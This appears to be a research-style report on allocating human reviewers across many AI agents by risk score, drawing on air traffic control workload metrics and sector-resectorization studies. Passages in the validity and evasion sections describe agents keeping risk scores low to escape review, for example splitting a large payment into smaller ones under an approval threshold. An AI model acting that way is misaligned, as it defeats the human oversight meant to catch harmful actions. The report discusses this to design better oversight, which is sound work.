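# Routing human review across AI agents by real-time risk, with evidence from air traffic control

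## Air traffic sectors and the oversight of many AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often over many steps, without a person directing each one. Agents answer customers' messages, change a company's code and make payments. A reviewer is a person who checks those actions and can approve, correct or stop them. One reviewer can follow one agent closely, but an organisation with hundreds of agents and a handful of reviewers has to choose, from minute to minute, which agents the reviewers watch.

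One way to choose which actions people review is by risk. Software gives each action a risk score, which estimates how likely the action is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be, or both. A trigger is a rule that calls for human review when a score or an event passes a set threshold. Escalation means sending the action to a reviewer instead of letting it run.

Air traffic control has long dealt with a similar shortage of attention. Its staff predict how hard each block of airspace will be to handle over the next hour or two, then change who handles it. This makes it a natural source of guidance, but a major limitation is that its measures predict workload, meaning the demand a task places on the person doing it. Routing reviewers by risk requires knowing where a review would prevent harm, which is often not where workload is highest.

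### How controllers divide the sky

*Air Traffic Control* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's rulebook for controllers, describes the system's primary purpose as preventing collisions and keeping traffic safe, orderly and quick. Controllers offer pilots additional services only as far as traffic and workload allow. *Chapter 2. General Control*, from the same body of rules, puts separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts ahead of a controller's other duties.

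En route control covers the middle of a flight, between the climb from one airport and the approach to the next. *Examining Airspace Structural Components and Configuration Practices for Dynamic Airspace Configuration* (Lee, Mercer and colleagues, 2008) describes how the United States organises it. Twenty centres share the domestic airspace, and each divides its part into sectors, which are blocks of airspace each managed by one controller or one small team. These controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

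An air traffic controller's work is largely looking ahead. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes what NATS, the British air traffic company, teaches its trainees. A controller tells pilots to turn, climb or descend, plans for traffic that has not yet arrived, and agrees with the controllers of neighbouring sectors where and at what altitude each aircraft will cross between them. Trainees also learn to leave aircraft on paths that will stay safely apart even if the controller gives no further instruction. Computers predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, but controllers still decide what to do about them.

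When an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, its controller starts a handoff. The FAA's *Section 4. Transfer of Radar Identification* uses this term for passing the aircraft's radar identity to the next controller when the aircraft will enter that controller's airspace and change radio contact. The receiving controller answers "radar contact" to confirm the identification and approve the entry. 123ATC's *Transfer of Control* reproduces the FAA's separate term for the moment when responsibility for keeping the aircraft separated from others passes to the next controller. In a looser sense that also suits AI agents, a handoff is the whole transfer of responsibility from one person to another.

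Each time an aircraft crosses a sector boundary, it must change radio frequency and the controllers must do some coordination. Smaller sectors give each controller fewer aircraft but create more of these crossings. Designers try to keep boundaries away from places where flight paths often conflict, because two controllers have to resolve a conflict near a boundary together. The number of aircraft a sector can hold depends on what its controllers can handle, as Lee and colleagues point out, and is lower than the number that would physically fit in the airspace.

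### What happens when a sector gets too busy

In the US system, the monitor alert parameter is the aircraft count at which software signals that a sector may have too much traffic. The software forecasts a sector's traffic for each minute and declares alerts for 15-minute intervals (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014, *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*). The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead, which leaves time to change the staffing or the traffic before the aircraft arrive.

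A model of controller workload supplies the baseline number, and staff can change it when storms, turbulence or broken navigation equipment make a sector harder to work. People also decide how to respond to an alert. Traffic managers analyse the period in question and recommend a response, which may be to do nothing. They must tell the affected area about every red alert, but about a yellow alert only if their analysis shows that abnormal operations will degrade the service. They log red alerts and their responses, and facilities later assess whether the responses helped. If the same sector sets off alerts at the same time every day, the facility looks for a lasting remedy, such as a new sector design.

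One response is resectorization, which means changing sector boundaries, or splitting and combining sectors, as traffic changes. Lee and colleagues give two examples. At Jacksonville Center, flights between Florida and the cities of the Northeast crowd into the same routes at different altitudes. At peak hours staff split the sectors by altitude, so each controller has fewer aircraft to handle and fewer labels cluttering the radar screen. At Kansas City Center, where traffic thins out at night, Lee and colleagues watched a team of two handle a single sector made from parts of eight daytime ones. A supervisor decides whether to combine sectors, and staff choose from configurations they prepared in advance. Controllers can also make informal changes, such as borrowing a strip of airspace from a neighbour when their traffic has to go around a storm.

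Moving sector boundaries does not help when there is more traffic than the available controllers or runways can handle, so managers restrict the traffic instead. For instance, when fog or low cloud reduces San Francisco's airport to one runway, the national command centre can order a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports. An organisation with too many AI agents can likewise reassign its reviewers or limit the demand on them.

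### The arithmetic of reviewing agents

Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents, each of which takes 20 consequential actions an hour, such as sending a payment or altering a live database. Reviewing all 1,000 actions at two minutes each would take about 33 reviewer-hours for every hour of operation. Cutting each review to 30 seconds would reduce that to about eight, but a reviewer probably can't learn much about a database change in that time.

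With three reviewers, the organisation can check 90 of the 1,000 actions. Suppose ten of the actions are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. Reviewers who pick at random will review about one of the ten. A perfect risk score would send them all ten and leave time for 80 other reviews. The case for routing by risk rests on this difference, and how much of it a real score would achieve has to be measured.

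The parts of the two systems correspond roughly as follows.

| Air traffic control | AI agents | Where the likeness weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Agent | A flight has a filed route; an agent works out its course of action as it goes |
| Sector | Group of agents under one reviewer | Aircraft in a sector can collide; agents in a group may have nothing to do with each other |
| Controller | Reviewer | A controller handles every aircraft; a reviewer sees a selection of actions |
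| Handoff between sectors | Handoff between reviewers | A radar display shows where an aircraft is; an agent's situation may lie in a long record of earlier steps |
| Traffic metric | Risk score | The metric predicts how busy a person will be; the score estimates harm |
| Splitting or combining sectors | Moving agents between reviewers | Geography suggests which sectors to join; nothing so obvious suggests which agents belong together |
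| Ground delay | Pausing agents or running fewer | Many agents can stop in the middle of a task |

### Why a busy agent is not the same as a risky one

It is reasonable to predict workload in air traffic control because the controller keeps the aircraft apart, and an overloaded controller may notice a conflict too late. But the link between workload and danger is indirect. The FAA says the alert warns that a sector's "efficiency may be degraded". The alert does not estimate the chance of a collision.

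With agents the link is weaker still. Take two of them, with invented figures. The first drafts 60 replies to customers an hour. Each takes two minutes to check, one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and such a mistake costs $100. The second makes one change an hour to a payment system. The change takes five minutes to check, one in 200 is faulty, and a fault costs $50,000. Assume that reviewers catch half of the errors they look at. The harm that a minute of review prevents is then

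(chance of error × cost of error × chance that the reviewer catches it) ÷ minutes per review.

That comes to 2.5 cents a minute for the first agent and $25 for the second. A workload metric would rank the first agent higher, because it generates 120 minutes of checking an hour and the second only five. An organisation that copied the air traffic method directly would therefore send its spare reviewer to the first agent's customer replies.

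The third term in the formula is easy to overlook. A risk score covers the chance and cost of an error, but a review can prevent the error only if the reviewer can recognise it and act in time. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that some systems run too fast for a person to intervene and that others are too poorly understood. Their example is an AI system changing code in a large program. Even the program's developers often cannot foresee what a change will do, so watching the changes in real time is of little use, while automated tests may catch the fault. By that reasoning, an organisation should sometimes block, test or redesign the actions with the highest risk scores, because a brief human review would add little.

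A bad measure is more dangerous when people review only a sample of actions. If the monitor alert parameter is set too high, a controller gets too many aircraft but is still responsible for all of them and can see them on the screen. With three reviewers and 1,000 AI agent actions, 910 run unreviewed, so if a dangerous action gets a low score, no reviewer will see it.

Reviewers of AI agents have an advantage over air traffic controllers because they can often pause an action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that "aircraft cannot be parked or paused", so controllers have to solve the problem while the traffic keeps moving. An agent can often wait ten minutes to send a payment, but perhaps not to respond to a cyberattack. Pausing also doesn't increase the number of actions reviewers can check. If all 1,000 actions waited for approval, the queue would grow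 by 910 every hour. Pausing gives reviewers more time for only a small number of actions, so the organisation still has to choose them well.

An AI agent may come to act in ways that keep its risk score low, either because it can detect which actions trigger a review or because its training has favoured actions that do not. Air traffic controllers do not face this problem, since aircraft do not disguise their complexity to escape notice.

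### Who is calling for oversight scaled to risk

The idea that human attention should follow risk had wide support by late 2026. Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety that May, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities, worked on the conclusions that followed in July. The contributors assume that people cannot approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions, so they recommend human decisions at defined points, with the amount of oversight depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They say organisations can combine prior approval, live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems, and can relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. They also recognise that reviewers can tire and approve actions without looking. However, their recommendations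 are principles and do not specify how to compare two agents that need attention at the same time.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, is closer to the air traffic case. It treats oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is the right test for a routing system too. They also distinguish between people who correct single outputs in real time, people who look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system, and people who enforce rules and contracts.

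An appendix applies this framework to air traffic control, where controllers watch the traffic and software in their own sectors, while supervisors watch the load across sectors and merge or split them. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight can fail when responsibility is unclear between controllers and supervisors, or when controllers have a heavy workload. The appendix is best read as a worked example, because it includes AI tools that recommend conflict-free paths, whereas Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work at NATS, report that the tools now in operation do not suggest actions. The framework also has no rule for ranking agents and leaves risk assessment to the organisation that adopts it. Gaube and colleagues add that real-time human oversight may not be feasible at all for systems of many interacting agents, which would then have to rely more on limits built in before deployment.

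Foster (2026) states the routing problem most directly in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. He argues that people used to give computers commands but now have to divide limited attention among systems that run continuously. Close supervision may work for one agent, but it does not work for hundreds. An organisation therefore needs an escalation policy that weighs the delay and distraction of an interruption against the danger of letting an agent proceed. Reviewers also need summaries, because nobody can read an agent's full history each time it asks for help. Foster does not propose a metric, but he lists tools for allocating attention among the near-term research priorities because the problem already affects deployed systems and existing techniques can be extended to address it.

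All three proposals support the principle, but none gives the number needed to put it into practice. Air traffic control has used such a number daily for years, which is the main reason to study it.

### Validity, reallocation cost and evasion

Three questions determine how much of the air traffic experience carries over. One is whether the metric is valid, meaning that it measures what its users think it measures. Afshar et al. (2016) reported criticism that the monitor alert parameter was calculated too simply and that some of its values did not mark the real point of overload. The FAA had been taking the values from a table based on the average time that flights spend in a sector. In 2018, the FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* replaced that table with a method based on workload. Researchers have also built metrics such as dynamic density, which adds measures of traffic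 complexity to the aircraft count.

A risk score is harder to check than any of these workload measures, because researchers can ask a controller how busy the last ten minutes were. To find out whether a score sends reviewers to the right actions, an organisation needs to know about both misses (dangerous actions that were allowed to run) and false alarms (safe actions that were escalated or blocked). It can identify false alarms from the reviewers' decisions, but misses may stay hidden until the damage appears, or may never be discovered.

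Reallocation cost is the time, effort and awareness that people lose when responsibility moves between them. Air traffic organisations take it seriously. When one controller relieves another at a position, the two go through a briefing with a checklist, and since July 2026 the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026) has required controllers to keep that checklist on display throughout. San Francisco's controllers plan a change of runway direction around a gap in the traffic, and supervisors first check that each position is ready. In the oversight of AI agents, these losses could cancel much of the gain from reallocation. A system that reassigns agents whenever the scores change might leave its reviewers constantly catching up. If each review takes one extra minute because the reviewer has to read an unfamiliar agent's recent history, the three reviewers in the example manage 60 reviews an hour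 instead of 90.

Air traffic control offers the least guidance on what happens when agents change their behavior in response to the review trigger. If payments above $10,000 require approval, an agent can split a larger payment into three smaller ones. Training that rewards finishing tasks without interruption could be enough to produce this habit, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Foster notes that an agent may have to judge when to ask for human input, which would give the system under review control over part of the trigger. He recommends enforcing the important limits in a small trusted mechanism outside the agent. That would stop an agent from skipping a required approval, but the three smaller payments would still go through because none of them requires one.

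## Field studies that predict controller workload

An aircraft count is the same for ten flights on parallel routes as for ten flights whose paths cross. In the 1990s, NASA researchers set out to build a measure that could distinguish these cases and be calculated by computer in real time. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998) proposed a formula in *Dynamic Density* and tested it against the activity of working controllers in Denver, which it tracked better than the aircraft count did. Researchers have since run more demanding tests of dynamic density and competing measures, some of them in simulators, and found weaker results.

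### The formula

Laudeman and colleagues asked three working controllers and two former ones what makes traffic hard to handle. They kept only the factors that software could compute from radar tracks and related data, because the measure had to run in real time. The general form is

dynamic density = (W₁ × TC₁) + (W₂ × TC₂) + … + (W₈ × TC₈) + TD + CI

where TD (traffic density) is the number of aircraft in the sector, each TC is a traffic complexity term, each W is that term's weight, and CI stands for controller intent. The software recalculates the terms every two minutes. The table shows what each one counts, along with two sets of weights that the study compared.

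| Term | Number of aircraft that… | Weight fitted to controllers' activity | Average weight in a survey of controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | are in the sector | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Heading change | turned by more than 15 degrees | 2.17 | 2.40 |
| Speed change | changed speed by more than 10 knots or Mach 0.02 | 0.15 (dropped) | 2.45 |
| Altitude change | climbed or descended more than 750 feet | 0.88 | 2.94 |
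| Minimum distance 0–5 | have their nearest neighbour within 5 nautical miles | 1.02 | 2.45 |
| Minimum distance 5–10 | have their nearest neighbour 5 to 10 miles away | 1.18 | 1.83 |
| Conflict predicted 0–25 | are heading for a conflict with an aircraft now within 25 miles | 0.10 (dropped) | 4.00 |
| Conflict predicted 25–40 | are heading for a conflict with an aircraft now 25 to 40 miles away | 1.85 | 3.00 |
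| Conflict predicted 40–70 | are heading for a conflict with an aircraft now 40 to 70 miles away | 1.85 | 2.11 |

The minimum distances are measured in three dimensions and leave out aircraft that the conflict terms already cover. In Denver, a predicted conflict meant the software projected that two aircraft would pass within 10 miles of each other in the next 20 minutes, with less than 2,000 feet of vertical separation (1,000 feet at lower altitudes).

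Two sectors with ten aircraft each can have different scores, even with every weight set to 1. If one aircraft turns in the first sector, its score is 10 + 1 = 11. If three aircraft turn in the second, four change altitude, two are within five miles of each other and two are heading for a conflict, its score is 10 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 21. The terms count aircraft, not pairs, so one close pair adds two points. Both sectors would score 10 on a plain aircraft count. The scale has no unit, though, so a score of 21 does not mean roughly twice the work of a score of 11.

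Laudeman and colleagues left the controller intent term out of the version they tested. Radar shows that an aircraft changed altitude but not why. A routine climb towards cruising height might take one instruction and little thought, while the same climb to pass above crossing traffic might follow several minutes of planning. The researchers thought intent would be difficult to quantify in a controlled experiment and "virtually impossible" to quantify in a working control room. They argued that the metric could still be useful if it did well enough without intent.

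### What the observers saw in Denver

The test covered four high-altitude sectors at the FAA's Denver centre during the morning and evening peaks. An observer sat behind each controller with a laptop and logged radio exchanges and certain uses of the radar display, such as zooming out or projecting an aircraft's path. The test measured workload as the number of these events in each two-minute interval. The observers collected 24.5 hours of data in 18 sessions. In trials before the test, pairs of observers had agreed 85% to 96% of the time.

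With all weights set to 1, dynamic density had an average correlation of 0.74 with activity, compared with 0.57 for the aircraft count. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variance in activity that the measure accounts for, which was 55% for dynamic density and 33% for the aircraft count.

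Dynamic density explained 22 percentage points more of the total variance in activity than the traffic count did, or about a third of what the count had left unexplained. This is the study's best-known figure, but Laudeman and colleagues describe it as variance "not accounted for by traffic density alone", which a reader could take to mean 22% of the remainder. The gain was largest where the count explained least. In four sessions, the count explained between 3% and 10% of the variance, and dynamic density explained between 36% and 52%. In one session, the count explained slightly more than dynamic density.

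The study also compared three ways of setting the weights. Unit weights treat every term alike. For the subjective weights, 65 controllers from Oakland rated how much work an aircraft in each situation causes, on a scale of 1 to 5. Regression weights were fitted to half of the Denver data. On the other half, the correlation with activity was 0.67 for unit weights, 0.65 for subjective weights and 0.71 for regression weights. Regression weights thus explained about 50% of the variance in activity, compared with 45% for unit weights, and subjective weights did no better than unit weights.

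The controllers' weights and the regression weights differed most for the most dangerous situation, a predicted conflict with an aircraft less than 25 miles away. Controllers gave it their highest weight, but its regression weight was almost zero, and Laudeman and colleagues dropped the term from the final formula. They suggest that it rarely occurred, since controllers normally keep converging aircraft from getting that close.

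In the example's busier sector, the regression formula gives a lower score when the two aircraft heading for a conflict are closer together. The sector gets 23.7 points if they are 30 miles apart but only 20.0 if they are 20 miles apart, because the formula no longer has a term for them at that distance. The survey weights give 39.9 points at 30 miles and 41.9 at 20. The regression did predict activity, as intended, but a formula fitted to everyday work can leave out something rare and dangerous. Reviewers of AI agents most need to see the rare and dangerous actions.

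### Why activity is an imperfect yardstick

Even the regression formula left half of the variance in activity unexplained. One likely cause, according to Laudeman and colleagues, is that almost every pilot who enters a sector in bad weather asks how rough the air is ahead. These calls take up the controller's time but don't change the radar track.

Much of a controller's work is invisible. A controller silently studying a difficult crossing looks idle to an observer counting radio calls and key presses. Sridhar, Sheth and Grabbe (1998), in *Airspace Complexity and its Application in Air Traffic Management*, add that rare, critical events put a heavy mental load on controllers, and they call for measures of that load as well as of physical activity.

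Part of the correlation also arises because the same instruction can raise both measures. Aircraft under radar control usually turn because a controller has told them to by radio. The turn raises the metric and the call raises the activity count, so the two would rise together even if the metric did not reflect how hard the traffic was. This objection applies most to heading change, the term with the largest regression weight, because controllers were steering many arrivals through these sectors.

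The Denver study tested how closely a metric tracks workload at the same moment. To guide decisions about moving staff, a metric must also work on forecasts, work for sectors and controllers it was not tuned on, and keep working when tools and procedures change.

### Fit: ratings in place of activity

*Dynamic Density*, a 2002 paper by Kopardekar and Magyarits on research by the FAA, NASA and several contractors, reports the largest test of fit. In it, 72 controllers and supervisors watched replays of traffic from 36 sectors at four US centres and rated its complexity from 1 to 7 every two minutes, which produced more than 6,400 ratings. They were not handling the traffic themselves.

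The project compared four metrics, one based on Laudeman's terms, and then pooled all their variables into a single formula. The formula had a correlation of 0.62 with the ratings and explained 39% of their variance, compared with 0.48 and 23% for the aircraft count. On 12 traffic samples that the researchers had set aside, the formula matched the rating for 23% of the observations and came within one point for 63%, though one point either way is a lenient standard on a seven-point scale.

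Manning and Pfleiderer (2006), in *Relationship of Sector Activity and Sector Complexity to Air Traffic Controller Taskload*, questioned what those ratings meant. They tried to predict how many commands controllers typed in 164 six-minute samples from the same project. The aircraft count explained 29% of the variance, the ratings 34%, and the two together 38%. A composite of published complexity factors, including severe weather, closely bunched aircraft and the mix of aircraft types, had a correlation of 0.01 with the typed commands and added nothing to the prediction.

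They concluded that the raters had probably judged how busy the controller was, because nobody had defined complexity for them and their ratings rose and fell with the number of aircraft. The composite gave every factor the same weight and assumed that more of each made traffic harder, although the raters had given lower ratings to samples with more climbing and descending aircraft. Its formula also differed from Laudeman's, so its failure does not refute dynamic density, but it does show that experts can choose plausible factors that together predict nothing.

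How well the plain aircraft count predicts workload depends heavily on the traffic and on how workload is measured. The count explained 33% of the variation in controller activity in Denver and 23% of the variation in ratings in the FAA project. It explained 69% in Crutchfield and Rosenberg (2007), *Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings*, where two former controllers rated simulated traffic around Chicago. A new metric's gain over the count on the same data is therefore more informative than its correlation alone.

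Another way to measure workload is to estimate how much of a controller's time the traffic will fill. Roychoudhury, Spirkovska and colleagues (2018), in *Survey of Methods to Predict Controller Workload*, describe a model of this type:

share of time in use = background share + (time per transfer × transfers per minute) + (time per scan × scans per minute) + (time per conflict × conflicts per minute)

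The background share is a fixed 10%, and the times are in minutes. Unlike dynamic density, the result has a plain meaning, but it still needs a limit. One group of experts in the survey put the limit at 90% of the available time, while another researcher argued that safety starts to suffer at 80%. Roychoudhury and colleagues also report that in 2018 the FAA still relied only on the monitor alert parameter, which is an aircraft count. Metrics that fit better had been available for twenty years by then.

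### Forecasting: what happens an hour ahead

A supervisor who wants to split a sector before it fills up needs a forecast. Sridhar and colleagues predicted the path of each aircraft in the Fort Worth centre's airspace and calculated dynamic density from the predicted positions. The forecasts were close to the true values five minutes ahead, but twenty minutes ahead they were badly wrong in a complex sector near the edge of the centre's airspace, because the software had no data on aircraft more than about 50 miles beyond that airspace.

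When the researchers added data out to 250 miles, the average error in that sector fell from 10.4 points to 4.1. Across ten sectors, it fell from 9.9 to 7.2. In one sector that handled departures, it stayed above 23 because the software ignored a flight until the first radar signal arrived. The forecasts also did not account for what controllers would do in the meantime.

Kopardekar and Magyarits tested predictions up to 120 minutes ahead. Their formula for current traffic performed worst when applied to predicted traffic. A new formula, fitted to the predictions and including look-ahead time as a variable, had a correlation of 0.63 with the ratings, compared with 0.41 for the predicted aircraft count. A metric fitted to clean data on current traffic evidently works poorly on forecasts.

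Some measures are much easier to forecast than others. In *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management*, Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the FAA, assessed the 41 measures that made up the four metrics. They found how far ahead they could forecast each measure before the correlation between forecast and outcome fell below 0.3, a lenient threshold because a correlation of 0.3 explains only 9% of the variance. They also checked how well each measure fitted the ratings, whether it duplicated another measure and whether it made sense. For example, adding an aircraft should never reduce the complexity.

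The twelve remaining measures included the aircraft count, the sector's monitor alert parameter and the sector's volume, which is easy to forecast. Eight of the twelve came from a metric by the company Wyndemere. Some of that metric's measures were smoothed over time so that a busy period arriving a few minutes late would cause less forecast error. Speed change was the only one of Laudeman's eight complexity terms to remain, and it was one of the two that Laudeman and colleagues had dropped. It added almost nothing once the other eleven measures were in the model.

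Later experience was less encouraging. In *Prediction of Traffic Complexity and Controller Workload in Mixed Equipage NextGen Environments*, Lee and Prevot report that some of the measures were so uncertain over two hours that the complexity values fluctuated significantly, and that many were unsuitable for live use.

A composite forecast is also hard to act on. Masalonis and colleagues point out that if the predicted aircraft count is three above the limit, managers can remove three flights, but a dynamic density score that is too high does not show them what to change. The researchers showed eight traffic coordinators a display with four separate workload measures. Some found it less useful than a single number, partly because they were used to working from the peak aircraft count. Others thought the separate bars would help them decide whether an alert was, in one coordinator's words,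 "really red".

### Transfer: other sectors and other controllers

Results from the FAA project suggested that workload models may not transfer well between centres. Kopardekar and Magyarits found that different metrics did best at different centres. Dynamic density worked best in Denver and worst in Cleveland, where they suspected that an important variable was missing. Masalonis and colleagues improved their predictions by fitting a separate model to each centre. The gain was statistically significant in seven of eight comparisons but small, so they thought one national model would be adequate to start with. But they had fitted that model to data from all the centres, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform at a new one.

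Abdul Rahman, Borst and colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands ran a stricter test in a simulator (*Cross-sector transferability of metrics for air traffic controller workload*, 2016). Eight people handled traffic in two invented sectors and rated their own workload every minute. All had taken an extensive course in air traffic control, but none was a working controller. The researchers fitted the weights of two NASA metrics in one sector and then used those weights in the other.

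They also tested their own university's "solution space" metric, which measures how much the surrounding traffic limits the headings and speeds open to each aircraft and has no weights to tune. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the workload ratings. Rank correlations are usually lower than the kind used in Denver.

| Metric | Sector 1 | Sector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average aircraft count | 0.30 | 0.28 |
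| Laudeman's terms, unit weights | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Laudeman's terms, weights from the same sector | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Laudeman's terms, weights from the other sector | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| The other NASA metric, weights from the same sector | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| The other NASA metric, weights from the other sector | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Solution space | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The best result in the table, 0.38, dropped to 0.23 with weights from the other sector. Results for Laudeman's terms were erratic. In Sector 1 the terms did better with the other sector's weights than with Sector 1's own, and Abdul Rahman and colleagues could find no logical explanation. Swapping weights between two groups of four participants had equally unpredictable effects. In one case the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, and in another it did not change. With unit weights, dynamic density did worse than the aircraft count in both sectors.

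The experiment had few participants, kept all the aircraft at one altitude and ran the simulation at four times normal speed. The researchers acknowledge that, with so few people, the fitted weights may have captured quirks of the data. They were also comparing their own university's metric with other metrics. The table is therefore weak evidence that the solution space is the best metric, but better evidence that weights fitted to a small sample can do more harm than good elsewhere.

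### Survival: new tools and procedures

Crutchfield and Rosenberg warned in 2007 that a metric built on past operations might fail when controllers got new equipment. Their example was data link, which sends instructions to the cockpit as digital messages. A model that counts messages would assign the same workload to a data link message as to one spoken over the radio.

In a 2010 simulation of four sectors at Kansas City Center, Lee and Prevot set the share of aircraft with data link at 10%, 50% or 90%. As the share rose, the controllers' average workload fell from 4.0 to 3.4 to 2.6 on a six-point scale, even though the average number of aircraft rose from 16 to 17 to 18. Aircraft count had a correlation of −0.913 with workload, so the old assumption that more aircraft meant more work would have predicted the wrong trend.

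They also tested an adjusted aircraft count, which took account of data link, weather, sector size, conflicts and the number of aircraft changing altitude. Its correlation with workload was +0.967. They had set its values largely by judgement instead of fitting them to a large past dataset. For example, controllers had handled up to 24 aircraft with data link in earlier simulations, against about 18 without it in normal operations, so they assumed that an aircraft without data link caused a third more work. Staff could easily understand the adjusted count because it looked like an aircraft count.

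These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the published significance levels imply that each rests on only six data points. The planners in the simulation also rerouted traffic whenever the adjusted count exceeded its limit. This kept the number of aircraft down when few had data link, which helped produce the negative correlation. The adjusted count also tracked workload imperfectly, falling only from 22 to 20 while workload fell by about a third.

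When people act on a metric, as with the rerouting, they change the conditions that produce the data. Later comparisons between the metric and workload then partly reflect those decisions.

Automation could change the controller's job more than data link did. NASA's *Urban Air Mobility Airspace Dynamic Density* looks for a new definition of dynamic density for city air traffic, where human controllers may be only one of several parties directing aircraft. A metric based on one controller's workload would miss much of what makes that airspace difficult to manage.

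### Machine-learning predictors since 2025

Researchers have recently replaced the weighted sum, in most cases, with machine learning, which can pick up interactions that a sum leaves out. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses three months of data from a busy sector above London, with 116,614 instructions to aircraft. The model represents each aircraft as a point and links two aircraft if their possible altitudes overlap. It uses a snapshot of the traffic to predict how many instructions controllers will give in the next ten minutes.

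The model clearly beat a rule of thumb based on the team's interviews with controllers. But Henderson and colleagues argue that the number of instructions is an incomplete measure of demand, for reasons that would also apply to the Denver study. A skilled controller may resolve a complicated situation with a few instructions, and the aircraft that receives an instruction may not be the one causing the difficulty. So they remove each aircraft from the snapshot in turn and measure how much the predicted number of instructions changes. This gives every aircraft its own score, so a supervisor can see where the demand comes from, which a single dynamic density number cannot show.

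The researchers checked those individual scores by examining example situations, not by comparing them with measured workload. They tested the instruction forecasts on a week of data left out of training, but that week came from the same sector and summer as the training data, so the test gives little evidence about whether the forecasts would work in other sectors or seasons.

In *Multimodal Deep Learning for ATCO Command Lifecycle Modeling and Workload Prediction*, Tan (2025) used flight paths, weather and images of the traffic to try to predict when controllers speak and for how long. Adding up the speaking time would give an estimate of workload. The best model explained 19% of the variance in the timing and length of commands, and a much simpler one explained 16%. Tan chose the best versions of the model using the same data as for the final figures, which tends to inflate them.

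Other new work focuses on the traffic. *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) uses past traffic to learn how aircraft affect one another, and *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) aims to improve traffic forecasts. Either could improve the inputs to a workload metric, but the metric would still have to pass the same four tests.

### What each test would demand of a metric for AI oversight

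An organisation should fit its risk score to the harm that reviews prevent. Fitting it to how busy reviewers are would repeat the problem with the Denver regression, which gave almost no weight to close conflicts. Reviewers may correct hundreds of clumsy customer replies for every faulty payment they stop. A score fitted to the number of times they step in would then be very good at finding clumsy replies, but might give almost no weight to the payment fault. The organisation should also check that its score beats a simple method, such as ranking actions by the amount of money at stake.

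A forecast must come early enough to leave time to bring in a reviewer. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to learn what a group of agents is doing, the metric has to give a useful warning at least ten minutes ahead, and its designers should fit and test it on forecasts made that far in advance. They also need data on tasks that are waiting to start, the equivalent of the departures missing from the Fort Worth forecasts. Some agents finish a task in seconds, and forecasting their individual actions may not be practical, so the organisation would have to score each action as it arrives.

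A transfer test should set aside whole agents and whole teams of reviewers. If developers split one agent's actions at random into training and test data, the score can do well by fitting patterns specific to that agent, and they will discover the problem only when they connect a new agent. The Delft results also suggest comparing fitted weights with equal weights before trusting them, particularly if dangerous actions are so rare that the fit depends on a few cases.

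The hardest test for a risk score may be whether it still works after the system changes, since an organisation can replace an agent's model or give it a new tool far more often than air traffic control changes its equipment. Each change could affect how well the score predicts risk, just as data link affected how well the aircraft count predicted workload. The organisation would need to repeat its tests after every major change and review more actions until it has the results. The tests need to include some actions with low scores, since reviewers would otherwise not find new risks that the score misses.

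## Simulator experiments on moving sector boundaries

Even a perfect forecast of an overload is useful only if moving the boundary causes less trouble than the overload would. Researchers have measured that trouble by having controllers handle simulated traffic while their sectors changed shape. In an FAA experiment, workload fell slightly after a single change that the controllers had practised. In a NASA experiment with three unfamiliar changes an hour, workload rose and stayed high after each change was over.

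### A rehearsed change between two centres

Hadley, Sollenberger and colleagues (2000) describe the FAA experiment in *Interfacility Boundary Adjustment*. Twelve working controllers took part in pairs, one handling a northern sector and the other a southern sector that belonged to a different centre. The airspace was invented, so nobody started with local knowledge. Each controller worked eight one-hour test runs.

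The boundary stayed fixed in half of the runs. In the other half, a block of airspace that the researchers had marked out in advance passed from one controller to the other after 17 minutes. When traffic was heavy, the northern controller gave a busy corridor to the southern one. When there were storms in the north, the southern controller gave up some airspace so that the northern one had room to steer aircraft around them. *Dynamic Resectorization in Air Traffic Control* (Stein, Della Rocco and Sollenberger, 2005) reports that the controllers had two minutes' notice and had to finish all the handoffs in that time.

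| Average per run | Heavy traffic, fixed boundary | Heavy traffic, moved boundary | Storms, fixed boundary | Storms, moved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, rated every five minutes (1–10) | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Difficulty, rated after the run (1–10) | 6.1 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Telephone calls between controllers | 10 | 14 | 46 | 26 |

Moving the boundary helped most in the storms, and the drop in workload was statistically significant only in that condition. With a fixed boundary, the northern controller had to call the southern one about every aircraft that detoured through southern airspace, and moving the boundary made most of those calls unnecessary. In heavy traffic, the controllers had little to discuss when the boundary was fixed. Moving it increased their calls because they had to coordinate the three to five aircraft in the corridor when it passed from one controller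 to the other.

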